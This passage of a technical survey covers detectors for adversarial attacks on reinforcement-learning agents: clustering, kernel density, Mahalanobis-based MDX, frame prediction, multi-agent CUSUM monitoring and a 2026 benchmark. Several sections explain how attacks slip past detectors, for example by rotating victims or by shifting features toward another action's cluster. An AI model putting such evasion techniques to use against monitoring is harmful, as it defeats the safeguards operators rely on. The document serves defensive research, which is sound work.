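The detector receives a stream of transitions τ₁, τ₂, τ₃ and so on. At each step it chooses between two hypotheses:

- H₀: τₜ comes from M, so there is no attack.
- H₁: τₜ comes from Mδ, so there is an attack.

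Statisticians call this change-point detection. The formulation covers attacks on actions and rewards, although the experiments alter only states. It also covers real changes in the physics, such as motor wear, which the detector cannot distinguish from an attack.

Some earlier change-point methods for reinforcement learning need a model of the transition function T and the reward function R. The clustering detector avoids this by reducing each transition to one number, its distance from the nearest cluster centre. In all four test tasks, a moving average of this distance over 1,000 transitions shifts clearly when the attacks begin, but in Mountain Car that many transitions span at least five episodes. The alarm uses single distances instead of the average and doesn't add up evidence over time as CUSUM does, so it can miss a small but lasting rise in distance.

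### From clusters to an alarm

The detector works in four steps:

1. Run the trained agent for 200 episodes without an attack and store every transition.
2. Group the stored transitions with k-means. This algorithm assigns each transition to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the centres settle.
3. For each cluster i, compute the mean radius βᵢ = (1/nᵢ) Σ d(τⱼ, cᵢ), the average distance of its nᵢ members from the centre cᵢ.
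4. During deployment, find the centre nearest to each new transition. If the distance is greater than that cluster's mean radius, raise an alarm and stop the agent.

If the stated limit of 30 steps per episode applied to the ten-by-ten grid, 200 episodes would yield at most 6,000 transitions, so the figure of about 25,000 stored transitions per task cannot be right for that grid. The published algorithm also has no scaling step, although scaling mattered as much as the choice of estimator in the 2022 tests.

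The share of clean transitions that lie beyond the mean radius depends on the shape of the cluster. In an evenly filled disc, the average distance from the centre is two-thirds of the disc's radius, and 56% of the points are farther out. In a two-dimensional bell-shaped cluster, the share is 46%. If new clean transitions are distributed like the stored ones, the detector flags roughly half of them. If these errors were independent, the chance of ten clean steps without an alarm would be about 0.1%.

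Setting the threshold from separate clean data controls the false-positive rate much better. Nearly all the detectors in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* use the 95th percentile of the scores on such data, so about 5% of clean steps raise an alarm. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, also set their threshold on a calibration set of clean transitions. Clean data can only fix the false-positive rate, because they contain no information about how altered transitions score, but the paper presents the result as a guaranteed detection rate.

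### The reported accuracy

With 1,024 clusters and the mean radius as threshold, Majadas and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Attack | Grid | Cart Pole | Mountain Car | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, more damage | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Learned, lower cost | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Uniform | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Value-function | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Strategically timed | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

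The two learned attacks are versions of the one trained by reinforcement learning, with different weights on damage and cost.

The paper gives no false-positive rates for this threshold. Its heading, "accuracy of attacks detected", suggests that the figures are detection rates. If so, the 0.61 in Mountain Car could be close to chance. With a false-positive rate of 0.46, for example, the balanced accuracy would be 0.575.

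The ROC curves, which plot the detection rate against the false-positive rate, use the shared threshold, so they don't show the false-positive rate of the mean radius. But they raise doubts about the 1.00 for the strategically timed attack in Acrobot. The paper describes the AUROC for this attack as one of the weaker results, and says that in Acrobot the detection rate and the false-positive rate rise together as the threshold changes. A detector that flags nearly everything would produce both findings.

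### The effect of more clusters

The ROC tests used 64, 256 and 1,024 clusters, and detection improved as the number increased. With few clusters, many clean transitions lie far from the nearest centre and look abnormal. More clusters fit the clean data more closely but take more time and memory to build.

The paper measures this fit by distortion, which in k-means is usually the sum of squared distances from the centres:

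| Clusters | Grid | Cart Pole | Mountain Car | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 20,793 | 614 | 9.8 | 25,867 |
| 256 | 445 | 140 | 1.3 | 9,768 |
| 1,024 | 0.0 | 41 | 0.2 | 2,995 |
| 2,048 | 0.0 | 22 | 0.1 | 1,224 |

In the grid, zero distortion means that every distinct stored transition coincides with a centre. All mean radii are then zero, and the detector becomes a lookup table that raises an alarm for any transition not in the reference set. This removes the problem with the mean radius but works only where transitions repeat exactly.

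The detector uses 1,024 clusters because its designers saw little benefit from more, but in Acrobot, doubling the number to 2,048 still reduces the distortion by 59%. With 25,000 transitions, a distortion of 2,995 corresponds to a typical distance of about 0.35 between a transition and its nearest cluster centre. The attacks in Acrobot changed four variables by at most 0.025 and the two angular velocities by at most 0.31 and 0.71, so many altered transitions are no farther from a centre than clean ones. In Cart Pole, the typical clean distance is only about 0.04, and the largest changes were ten to twenty times that. This difference fits the better ROC results in Cart Pole.

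Mountain Car doesn't fit this pattern. Its typical clean distance is about 0.003 and its changes reached 0.025, yet it was the hardest task in the accuracy table.

### Why rarely visited regions give an attack away

A transition has low density when the next state is implausible or the starting state is rare. An attack that pushes the agent off its usual path therefore raises the anomaly score for both reasons.

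Suppose an attacker changes only the next state, by 0.05, in a well-covered region. The transition then lies 0.05 from its clean counterpart. Now suppose earlier attacks have moved the agent into a region 0.3 away from any stored state. The starting state and the next state are each 0.3 from the stored data, so the transition is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42, away from it, even if the current observation is true.

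The paper's results describe the learned attacks as generally easier to detect, while its conclusion describes complex attacks as harder to detect. These descriptions are compatible because such attacks cause large distances while they last, but alarms that continue afterwards count as false positives. An operator might still want those alarms, because the agent is in a situation it has rarely practised.

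An attack's timing within the episode matters for the same reason. The reference sets contain many transitions from early in episodes, so early attacks tend to resemble clean data. The value-function attack occurs mostly near the goal, and the AUROC for detecting it was above 0.8 in all four tasks.

Prashant and colleagues measured unfamiliar states and changed dynamics separately. Their detector uses five neural networks that reconstruct the next state given the current one, with the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. Changed dynamics meant different physics, such as a heavier pole, or random changes to the agent's actions. The AUROC was higher for unfamiliar states in every task:

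| Task | Unfamiliar states | Changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 0.771 | 0.747 |
| Pendulum | 0.797 | 0.733 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Ant (a four-legged robot) | 0.936 | 0.814 |

The comparison is only rough because the unfamiliar states were chosen to be clear examples, such as very high speeds. None of these tests included an attacker who altered observations.

### Predicting the next frame

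An earlier detector also compared each observation with what had come before. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a neural network to predict the current frame of a video game from past frames and actions. (Yen-Chen Lin also led the work on strategically timed attacks.) The policy computes its action probabilities twice, for the observed frame xₜ and for the predicted frame x̂ₜ. The anomaly score is the total difference,

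D = Σₐ |π(a|xₜ) − π(a|x̂ₜ)|,

and the detector raises an alarm when D passes a threshold. If the probabilities of three actions are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the observed frame and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for the predicted one, D is 1.2. The maximum is 2.

In the maze, this method would predict s₁₁ after the move up from s₂₁ and compare the policy's choices in s₁₁ and s₀₁. If the policy chooses the same action in both cells, the method doesn't flag the impossible move, but the move doesn't change the agent's next action either. The clustering detector doesn't use the policy's choices, so it would flag the move either way.

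In experiments on five Atari games, the prediction network for each game learned from a million frames, recorded while the agent chose 30% of its actions at random. Three gradient attacks altered half of the steps, changing each pixel by at most 0.003. The detector did better overall than three methods designed for single images. Only attacks that changed the agent's action counted as positives. This criterion suits a detector that compares actions, but the results don't show how often it detects other alterations.

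After an alarm, the agent can act on the predicted frame instead of the observed one. In tests, it kept much of its normal score even when a large share of the steps was under attack. The attacker could also alter the past frames used for the prediction, but those changes were designed to mislead the policy and had little effect on the prediction network.

The method depends on predicting the next frame accurately. In Pong, versions of the network with smaller prediction errors detected attacks better. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend the method for games and controlled robotics, where the next frame is fairly predictable. The attacker in their experiments knew the policy's parameters but did not know that a detector was in use.

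### False states that the environment could have produced

Transition checks work well in the maze because each move has only one possible result. Suppose instead that 10% of upward moves slip into the cell on the left. After a normal upward move, the attacker can report a slip. The reference set already contains this transition, so the distance to the nearest stored transition is zero. The uniform attack may have produced some false moves of this kind in the ten-by-ten grid, which the paper calls stochastic. They could be one reason the accuracy there was only 0.84.

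A false state that looks plausible on its own still has to fit the next observation. If the attacker goes back to showing true observations too soon, the transition from the false state to the true one may be impossible. An attacker who controls every observation can avoid this by inventing a whole trajectory.

Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an attacker who first watches the system to learn its dynamics and then sends the agent states generated from the learned model. Their detector checks whether the observed rewards and next states agree, on average, with the agent's Q-values. It can guarantee detection without false alarms, with high probability over a long enough run, only if

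Φ_min > 2(1 + γ)ε̄.

Φ_min is the smallest shift in expected value, across all states and actions, that the attacker's modelling errors cause, and ε̄ is an upper bound on the error in the agent's Q-values. If the attacker's model is perfect, Φ_min is zero and the condition cannot hold.

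## Densities over a policy's internal features and over actions

Villanueva and colleagues' detector worked with short rows of numbers, 11 for a Cart Pole transition. But in Pistonball, a cooperative game played from images, each agent receives a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels, or 21,168 numbers. By Chen's formula, halving the error of a kernel density estimate would then take 2 to the power of 10,586 times as much data. The formula exaggerates the difficulty, because game images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows, but no practical reference set covers the space of raw images densely.

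Distances between raw images are also a poor measure of danger. When a white ball of four pixels moves to a new spot on a black background, eight pixels change completely, which gives a Euclidean distance of 4.9 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. An attack limited to changes of 1/255 per number in the image reduced a Pong agent to its minimum score. Even if such an attack changes every number by that much, the distance is only 0.57, so ordinary play would look far more abnormal than the attack.

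An attack that changes the agent's action must also change the policy network's activations, even if it barely changes the image. Some detectors therefore model those activations, and others model only the actions.

### One Gaussian per action

A policy network turns an image into a shorter row of numbers, called features, and computes its action from them. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, present a detector called MDX that measures how unusual these features are. An earlier version appeared as *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The method has four steps:

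1. Run the trained policy on clean states and record the features and the chosen action for each state.
2. Group the features by action and fit a Gaussian, or bell-shaped distribution, to each group. Each Gaussian has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together.
3. For a new state with features f, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to each group, M² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ), and keep the smallest.
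4. Raise an alarm if that distance exceeds a threshold.

A single Gaussian for all actions would fit the features poorly. The network has to separate states in which it chooses different actions, so their features tend to form distinct groups, and one wide Gaussian would assign a high density to the empty space between them.

Within one action's group, half of M² equals the negative logarithm of the density plus a constant. The constant differs between actions because the density of a widely scattered group has a lower peak. MDX leaves out this constant when it compares distances.

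### Why correlation matters

Suppose there are only two features, both with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One rises with the height of the ball and the other with the height of the agent's paddle. A good player keeps the paddle near the ball, so let the correlation between the features be 0.9. The squared distance is then

M² = (x² − 1.8xy + y²)/0.19.

With no correlation it would be x² + y², the ordinary squared Euclidean distance. The table compares the two formulas, using 5.99 as the threshold:

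| Features (ball, paddle) | M² with correlation 0 | M² with correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 8.00, alarm | 4.21, no alarm |
| (0.6, −0.6) | 0.72, no alarm | 7.20, alarm |
| (1.5, −1.5) | 4.50, no alarm | 45.00, alarm |

At (2, 2), the ball and the paddle are both unusually high, which is consistent with good play. At (0.6, −0.6), each feature's value is ordinary on its own, but the combination is rare.

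MDX also uses principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the features vary most and drops the rest. This makes the covariance easier to estimate, but it can remove evidence that an observation was altered. In the example, 95% of the variance lies along the direction in which ball and paddle rise together. A detector that kept only this direction would place (0.6, −0.6) exactly at the mean. The dropped directions can still affect the agent's action, so an attack along one of them may do harm without raising the detector's score.

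### Three ways to set the threshold

The basic version of MDX uses a chi-squared test. If a group of features follows a Gaussian, M² follows a chi-squared distribution that depends only on the number of features. For a false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold is 5.99 with two features and 43.8 with 30.

The 2021 paper also treats the smallest distance over all actions as chi-squared, which is only approximately right. With one feature and two actions whose groups have means of 0 and 2 and a variance of 1 each, a clean state from the first group lies more than 1.96 from its own mean 5% of the time. Half of those states lie on the second group's side, and nearly all of that half are close enough to its mean to pass, so the actual false-positive rate is about 2.5%. The approximation therefore leads to fewer false alarms than intended, but it also lets altered states pass more easily.

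The Gaussian assumption can cause a larger error. Many networks use units that output zero for all negative inputs, so a feature may be exactly zero in many states and positive in the rest. The chi-squared threshold can then give a false-positive rate well above or below the intended one.

The robust version of MDX is designed for reference sets that contain some altered states. Suppose nine clean states have feature values from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, and three altered states all have a value of 10. A Gaussian fitted to all twelve has a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 20. Another altered state at 10 then has an M² of 56.25/20, or 2.8. This is below the one-feature threshold of 3.84, so the state is not flagged, because the three altered states in the reference set raised the mean and variance.

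The minimum covariance determinant, a common robust estimator, searches for the most compact subset of the points of a chosen size and computes the mean and covariance from it. With a subset of nine, it would leave out the three altered values, and M² would rise to 60 before the usual correction for the omitted points. It tolerates contamination up to roughly the share of points it leaves out, which can be almost half. It gives no guarantee about false alarms, because the threshold still depends on the shape of the clean features.

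The revised paper adds a conformal version, which drops the Gaussian assumption. It compares a new state's score with the scores of m clean states that played no part in fitting the detector. The conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of clean scores at least as high as the new one)/(m + 1).

With 99 held-out states and an intended false-positive rate of 5%, the detector raises an alarm when at most four of them score at least as high as the new state. If the new state is clean and exchangeable with the other 99, the probability of an alarm is at most 5%, whatever the distribution of the features. This probability is an average over possible sets of held-out states, so a particular set can give a higher rate.

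A 5% false-alarm rate is high for an agent that acts many times per episode, because it allows an average of ten false alarms in 200 steps. With m held-out states, p cannot be smaller than 1/(m + 1), so a rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 of them. Even with enough held-out states, exchangeability is doubtful because consecutive states are similar.

Even with a robust fit, the detector needs clean calibration data. If five of the 99 held-out states are altered and score as high as a new altered state, the new state's p-value is 0.06 and the detector raises no alarm. Neither the robust nor the conformal version guarantees a detection rate, and the same is true of any threshold set on clean data alone.

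### Random, adversarial and unfamiliar states

The experiments with MDX cover random, adversarial and out-of-distribution states (states outside what the policy learned to handle). The 2021 version was evaluated on Atari games, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues later added classical control tasks and autonomous driving. They report that the detector works in all of these settings.

How well a feature detector works depends on the kind of abnormal state. Random noise isn't designed to move the features towards another action's group, so if it changes them much, it will usually move them away from all groups. Whether the detector flags an unfamiliar image depends on what the network learned to ignore. If a policy ignores the background, a new background may leave the features almost unchanged, in which case the detector won't flag it.

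Adversarial changes are harder to detect because an attacker can move the features close to those typical of the wrong action. Suppose the features for "up" centre on (0, 0) and those for "down" on (6, 0), with no correlation and a variance of 1, and the agent chooses the action with the nearer centre. A clean state has features (0, 0). An attack that moves them to (3.2, 0) makes the agent choose "down", but the squared distance to the nearer centre is 7.84, above the threshold of 5.99, so the detector raises an alarm. An attack that moves them to (5, 0) also makes the agent choose "down", but the squared distance is 1, so the detector raises no alarm.

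MDX examines one state at a time, so it misses this attack for the same reason that the state detector missed the false cell in the maze. A tight attack budget may prevent the larger move, but an attacker with access to the network can also include the Mahalanobis distance in the gradient calculation.

The 2021 framework also uses the detector during training to remove suspect states, so that the agent does not learn from them. This extends density detection to poisoning attacks. The robust version is useful here because the data may not be clean. However, a learning agent also reaches new states without any attack, and its features change as the network learns. A filter with a 5% false-positive rate discards one clean state in 20, and the discarded states tend to be unusual ones, which may be the most informative.

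### Teammates that predict each other's actions

In a team of agents, each member can monitor the others' actions. In *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023) trained a recurrent neural network, a network with a memory of earlier inputs, to predict the probability of each action a teammate might take from the observer's own observations alone. If a teammate keeps choosing actions that the network predicted were unlikely, the observer treats that teammate as compromised.

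The attacker in this work controls one agent's actions, either directly or by altering its observations. The detector responds to the resulting behaviour, whatever its cause. It therefore works even when the attacker fully controls the victim, in which case the victim's own alarm could not be trusted. But an observation attack that leaves the action unchanged gives the detector no evidence, and an alarm identifies a teammate without showing which observation, if any, was false.

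The 2023 detector needs a finite list of actions. For continuous actions, such as forces on a robot's joints, it would have to divide each dimension into intervals. With three intervals per dimension, five dimensions give 243 actions and nine give 19,683. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead predict a Gaussian, whose mean and covariance take 20 numbers in five dimensions and 54 in nine.

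The recurrent network learns from clean episodes by maximising the likelihood of the teammate's actual actions. At each step it outputs a new mean and covariance, so the density adapts to the situation. The score compares the density of the actual action a with the highest density anywhere:

z = log[f(a)/max f] = −½ (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ).

Here z is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, now measured between an action and its prediction. Dividing the density by its maximum adjusts for how certain the prediction is. With one action dimension, an action one standard deviation from the mean has a density of 2.42 when the standard deviation is 0.1 and 0.242 when it is 1, but z is −0.5 in both cases.

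If the Gaussian is correct, the average of z is −d/2 and its variance is d/2, where d is the number of action dimensions. These values stay the same throughout an episode even though the predictions change, which makes it possible to use CUSUM. The detector keeps two running totals, one for scores that are too low and one for scores that are too high:

c⁻ = max(0, c⁻ + (m − z)/σ − w)

c⁺ = max(0, c⁺ + (z − m)/σ − w).

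Here m is the expected score, σ its standard deviation, and w the allowance for ordinary fluctuation. With four dimensions, m is −2 and σ is about 1.41. If w is 0.5 and the limit is 4, an attack that holds z at −4 adds 0.91 to c⁻ at every step and sets off the alarm at the fifth. An attacker who always plays the predicted mean, so that z is 0, adds the same amount to c⁺ and sets off an alarm just as quickly, because real actions normally scatter around their prediction.

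### Results in four cooperative games

The 2025 paper tested the detector in four games. In Multiwalker, five two-legged robots carry a package. In Tag, three predators chase a prey agent, and in World Comm, four agents chase an opponent that can hide in forests. In Pistonball, ten pistons move a ball across the screen. Each attack ran for 500 episodes against one victim, and an episode counted as detected if any teammate raised an alarm.

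The random attack chose actions uniformly. The learned attack used reinforcement learning to minimise the team's reward, and the gradient attack shifted each action in a direction that lowered its estimated value. Two detector-aware attacks could observe the scores and also received a penalty for moving z away from its expected value, with a heavier penalty in version B than in version A. The table gives the AUROC, with the team's average reward in brackets:

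| Attack | Multiwalker | Tag | World Comm | Pistonball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−12.7) | (101.8) | (37.6) | (228.6) |
| Learned | 0.996 (−107.6) | 0.993 (64.9) | 0.995 (26.7) | 0.999 (83.1) |
| Random | 0.995 (−75.6) | 0.843 (68.1) | 0.677 (30.4) | 0.997 (202.1) |
| Gradient | 0.674 (−42.7) | 0.653 (90.4) | 0.884 (34.7) | 0.581 (215.1) |
| Detector-aware A | 0.929 (−96.9) | 0.988 (65.1) | 0.992 (27.8) | 0.907 (95.5) |
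| Detector-aware B | 0.954 (−89.6) | 0.968 (69.2) | 0.912 (30.1) | 0.876 (139.3) |

The most damaging attack was almost perfectly detectable in every game. In World Comm, the random attack reduced the team's reward by 7.2 points, about two-thirds of the 10.9 lost to the worst attack, but it was detected with an AUROC of only 0.677. These results don't support Kazari and colleagues' description of the random attack's effect as negligible, or their conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can partly escape detection.

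The random attack also outdid a detector-aware one in World Comm, where version B reduced performance by 7.5 points but was much easier to detect, at 0.912. The pattern was the same in Tag. The detector-aware attacks were therefore not the stealthiest possible for the damage they did. This may be partly because their penalty applies to every deviation of z from its average, including fluctuations that also occur with clean actions.

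Correlation between action dimensions also mattered here, as it did for the ball and paddle. When the detector assumed independent dimensions, the AUROC against the random attack fell from 0.99 to 0.73 in Multiwalker and from 0.84 to 0.53 in Tag. Adding up evidence with CUSUM helped too, since replacing it with an average over a window lowered the AUROC against the random attack in Multiwalker from 0.995 to 0.68. The result also depended on the allowance w, which an operator would have to choose without knowing the attack. In the same test, the AUROC was 0.85 with w = 0, 0.99 with w = 0.5 and 0.55 with w = 1.

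Detecting the most damaging attacks took fewer than five steps on average, at a very low false-positive rate. This average excludes episodes in which the detector never raised an alarm. In Tag, an episode lasts 25 steps, so five steps are a fifth of the game.

The paper supports its Gaussian assumption by showing that clean scores average close to −d/2, for instance −2.010 instead of −2 in Multiwalker. But any distribution with the predicted mean and covariance has this average, even if it isn't Gaussian. Suppose a teammate takes action +1 or −1, and the observer considers both equally likely. The mean is 0, the variance is 1, and the score z is always −0.5, which equals −d/2 for d = 1. An attacker who makes the teammate play +1 every time, even when −1 is right, leaves every score unchanged. The paper acknowledges that a single Gaussian can fit such cases badly, and suggests a centralised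 detector when agents' observations reveal little about each other.

Kazari and colleagues also adapted MDX to this setting. Each agent divided its own actions into classes, fitted a Gaussian to the features of its observations in each class, and checked new observations against these Gaussians. The AUROC was 0.61 in Multiwalker and 0.55 in Tag against the learned attack, and 0.5 against the random and gradient attacks. The observers' own observations were genuine, so this is not a fair test of MDX as a defence for the victim. It does show that a teammate's abnormal actions may leave little trace in what other agents observe, even when the attack can be detected from the actions themselves.

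### An attack that changes its victim

*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses detectors to measure how stealthy an attack is. At each step, its attack, AdapAM, selects one agent, chooses the action that would hurt the team most, and alters that agent's observation to induce that action. AdapAM is a black-box attack that computes these changes on substitute networks trained to imitate the agents. During its own training it can also take over an agent's actions, but during deployment it can alter only observations.

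A comparison in eight multi-agent tasks tested the stealth of AdapAM and four other attacks. AdapAM's altered observations were the closest to the true ones, and existing attack detectors raised alarms least often against it.

A detector that monitors actions does not measure the size of the change to the observation, so it can easily detect a tiny change that causes a bizarre action but can miss a large one that causes a plausible action. AdapAM is not a detector-aware attack, because its training reward includes only the team's loss and no penalty for detection.

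Changing victims could still help an attacker avoid a detector that keeps a separate total for each agent. In the CUSUM example, attacking one agent added 0.91 to its total per step and set off the alarm at the fifth step. If the attack rotates evenly among five agents, each has four clean steps between attacks. With average clean scores, the allowance of 0.5 per step brings the total back to zero after two clean steps, so the alarm never goes off. But a sufficiently extreme action would exceed the limit in one step.

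## How detectors are tested: a 2026 benchmark

Each group that developed a detector described so far chose its own tasks, attacks and measures, so the detectors' scores are hard to compare. *OOD-RL-Bench*, which Emil Mittag, Richard Dazeley and Peter Vamplew published in July 2026, runs eight detectors on the same recordings with the same faults. One of the eight is kernel density on single states, the simplest form of the defence.

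### One agent and nine faults

In LunarLander, the agent lands a small craft with a main engine and two side engines. The state is eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, the tilt, the angular velocity, and two flags that change from 0 to 1 when a leg touches the ground. The benchmark uses a single trained deep Q-network, whose average score of about 230 counts as solving the task.

All eight detectors learned what is normal from the same 30 clean episodes. They then scored 20 altered episodes for each of nine faults. An episode lasts at most 500 steps and every fault starts at step 166, which leaves at most 334 steps to detect it.

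| Fault | Where it acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| State noise | Recording | All eight numbers fluctuate at random |
| Dropout | Recording | Numbers drop to zero at random |
| Correlation break | Recording | Values of some variables trade places across time |
| Regime switch | Recording | All numbers shift and scatter more widely |
| Observation delay | Recording | Each observation is up to ten steps old |
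| Stuck actuator | Live flight | The engines often repeat an old action |
| Dynamics scaling | Live flight | Every change in the state grows by a constant factor |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | Live flight | The same, but only when the main engine fires |
| Gradual drift | Live flight | The factor rises slowly over 200 steps |

For the five recording faults, the agent flew on true observations and the benchmark altered the stored observations afterwards, so these faults did not affect the flight. Engine and physics faults have to act during the flight because every later state depends on them.

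Besides kernel density, the benchmark includes the Mahalanobis distance to a single Gaussian, a CUSUM test, and an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input and then reconstructs it, with the reconstruction error as the score. Another detector uses time-series features, which are statistics such as the mean and spread of recent observations. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) samples predictions of the next state from several neural networks and takes the smallest error as its score. Ensemble disagreement measures how much such predictions differ. The Lyapunov detector measures how quickly two similar stretches of trajectory move apart.

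### Comparing scores from the same time steps

A detector's scores can rise during an episode even if nothing is wrong. Suppose the scores over six clean steps are 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, and a fault starting at the fourth step leaves them unchanged. Every score from the fourth step on is higher than every earlier one, so an evaluation that compares the steps before and after the onset gives a perfect AUROC of 1, even though the scores would have risen the same way without the fault.

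Matched-time comparison removes this error. For each altered episode, the benchmark takes a clean episode with the same random seed and uses its scores from the same time steps. In the example, the altered and clean steps both have scores of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, so the AUROC is 0.5 when ties count as half.

The correction matters most for the Lyapunov detector. Its average AUROC was 0.901 when the evaluation compared late steps with early ones, and 0.539 when the times were matched. When the old comparison was applied to completely clean flights, with every step from 166 onwards treated as faulty, the Lyapunov detector still scored 0.812, and five others scored between 0.64 and 0.68.

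Kernel density scored 0.376 on the clean flights, which means its anomaly scores tended to fall during a flight. Comparing late steps with early ones would therefore have made it look worse than it was. PEDM's average fell from 0.935 to 0.874 after the correction, but it remained the best detector.

Benchmarks in other fields have a similar problem. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed and are Creating the Illusion of Progress*, criticise popular datasets for what they call run-to-failure bias. The anomaly often comes near the end of a series, so a method that guesses a late point does well. They also found that a single line of code with suitable settings could solve 316 of the 367 series in a widely used Yahoo collection.

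Even at matched times, the comparison includes the later consequences of a live fault as well as the fault itself, because the craft soon leaves the path of its clean counterpart. An operator also has no clean counterpart of the flight in progress, so if clean scores rise late in an episode, a fixed threshold will still cause more false alarms there.

### Kernel density in the results

The table gives averages over the nine faults. The false-positive rate is the share of clean steps that raise an alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the altered ones. A detector that guesses at random would have a rate of about 0.95.

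| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 0.378 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 0.642 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.743 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 0.742 | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 0.806 | 145.5 |

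Kernel density came third, but its results varied widely between faults. It was the best detector for the regime switch, with an AUROC of 0.997, and for the stuck actuator, with 0.919. Its average over the other seven faults was only 0.665.

The regime switch is easy for a density detector to catch because it shifts every variable at once. At full severity, each of the eight variables shifts by two standard deviations, for a combined shift of √8 × 2, or about 5.7 standard deviations. The wider scatter moves many observations even farther. The kernel density detector flagged the switch immediately, with a false-positive rate of 0.006.

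Kernel density detects the stuck actuator less directly. The recording contains the action the agent commanded, not the one the engines carried out, so it doesn't show the fault itself. Kernel density responds later, when the wrong engine action has pushed the craft into states that are rare in normal flight. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew therefore warn against reading this result as a diagnosis of the engine.

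This delayed effect may also explain why an AUROC of 0.919 came with a false-positive rate of 0.509. Every step after the onset counts as altered, even while the craft is still near its usual path. If 90% of the altered steps score higher than any clean step and the other 10% score just like clean ones, the AUROC is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95. To catch 95% of the altered steps, the threshold must be low enough to flag half of those that look clean, and it then flags half of all clean steps as well.

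The delays depend on each detector's threshold, which comes from clean data. An episode with no alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps. Kernel density's average delay of 163 steps could therefore mean that the alarm usually came about halfway through the remaining flight, or that it came immediately in about half of the episodes and never in the rest.

PEDM shows how far ranking and alarms can differ. Its threshold is the highest score on held-out clean transitions, and altered transitions often scored above their clean counterparts but still below this limit. Here are the best detectors by AUROC for each fault, with their delays:

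| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| State noise | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Dropout | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Correlation break | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Regime switch | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Observation delay | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Stuck actuator | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Dynamics scaling | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
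| Action-conditioned dynamics | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |
| Gradual drift | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |

Under action-conditioned dynamics, PEDM ranked the altered steps better than any other detector, but it almost never raised an alarm. A short delay can be just as misleading as a good ranking. CUSUM had the shortest delay for this fault, 146 steps, but its AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than chance, so its alarms after the onset were probably false alarms that happened to come at the right time.

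These results list only the best or fastest detectors for each fault, so they omit most of kernel density's weaker scores. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by the same authors, gives some of them for ten newly trained lander agents. Averaged over five levels of severity, kernel density's AUROC was 0.647 for the correlation break, 0.602 for dynamics scaling and 0.556 for gradual drift. In a correlation break, each variable stays in its usual range, and only the combinations of values and their order become abnormal. Under gradual drift, the physics is almost normal at first, and the states become unusual only as the effects build up.

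### Why delayed observations escape

Kernel density's lowest score on the lander was an AUROC of 0.509, close to chance, under observation delay. A count of the states shows that a better bandwidth or more data would hardly help.

With a delay of ten steps, the observations recorded at steps 166 to 499 are the true states from steps 156 to 489. The clean comparison uses the true states from steps 166 to 499. The two sets contain 334 states each and share 324 of them, and a detector that examines one state at a time gives the shared states the same scores in both sets. Comparing these 324 scores with themselves gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The ten remaining states on each side appear in only about 6% of all pairs, so the overall AUROC must lie between 0.47 and 0.53. The follow-up's results for the two other detectors that score single states are also in this range, at 0.504 for the Mahalanobis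 distance and 0.507 for the autoencoder.

A transition detector has only slightly more evidence of the delay. If the state and the next state are equally late, the observed move really happened, and only the recorded action comes from a different moment. When the agent chose the same action at both moments, the whole transition is genuine. PEDM had the best AUROC in the benchmark for this fault, 0.697, but catching 95% of the altered steps would have meant false alarms on 85% of the clean ones.

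### False alarms when attacks are rare

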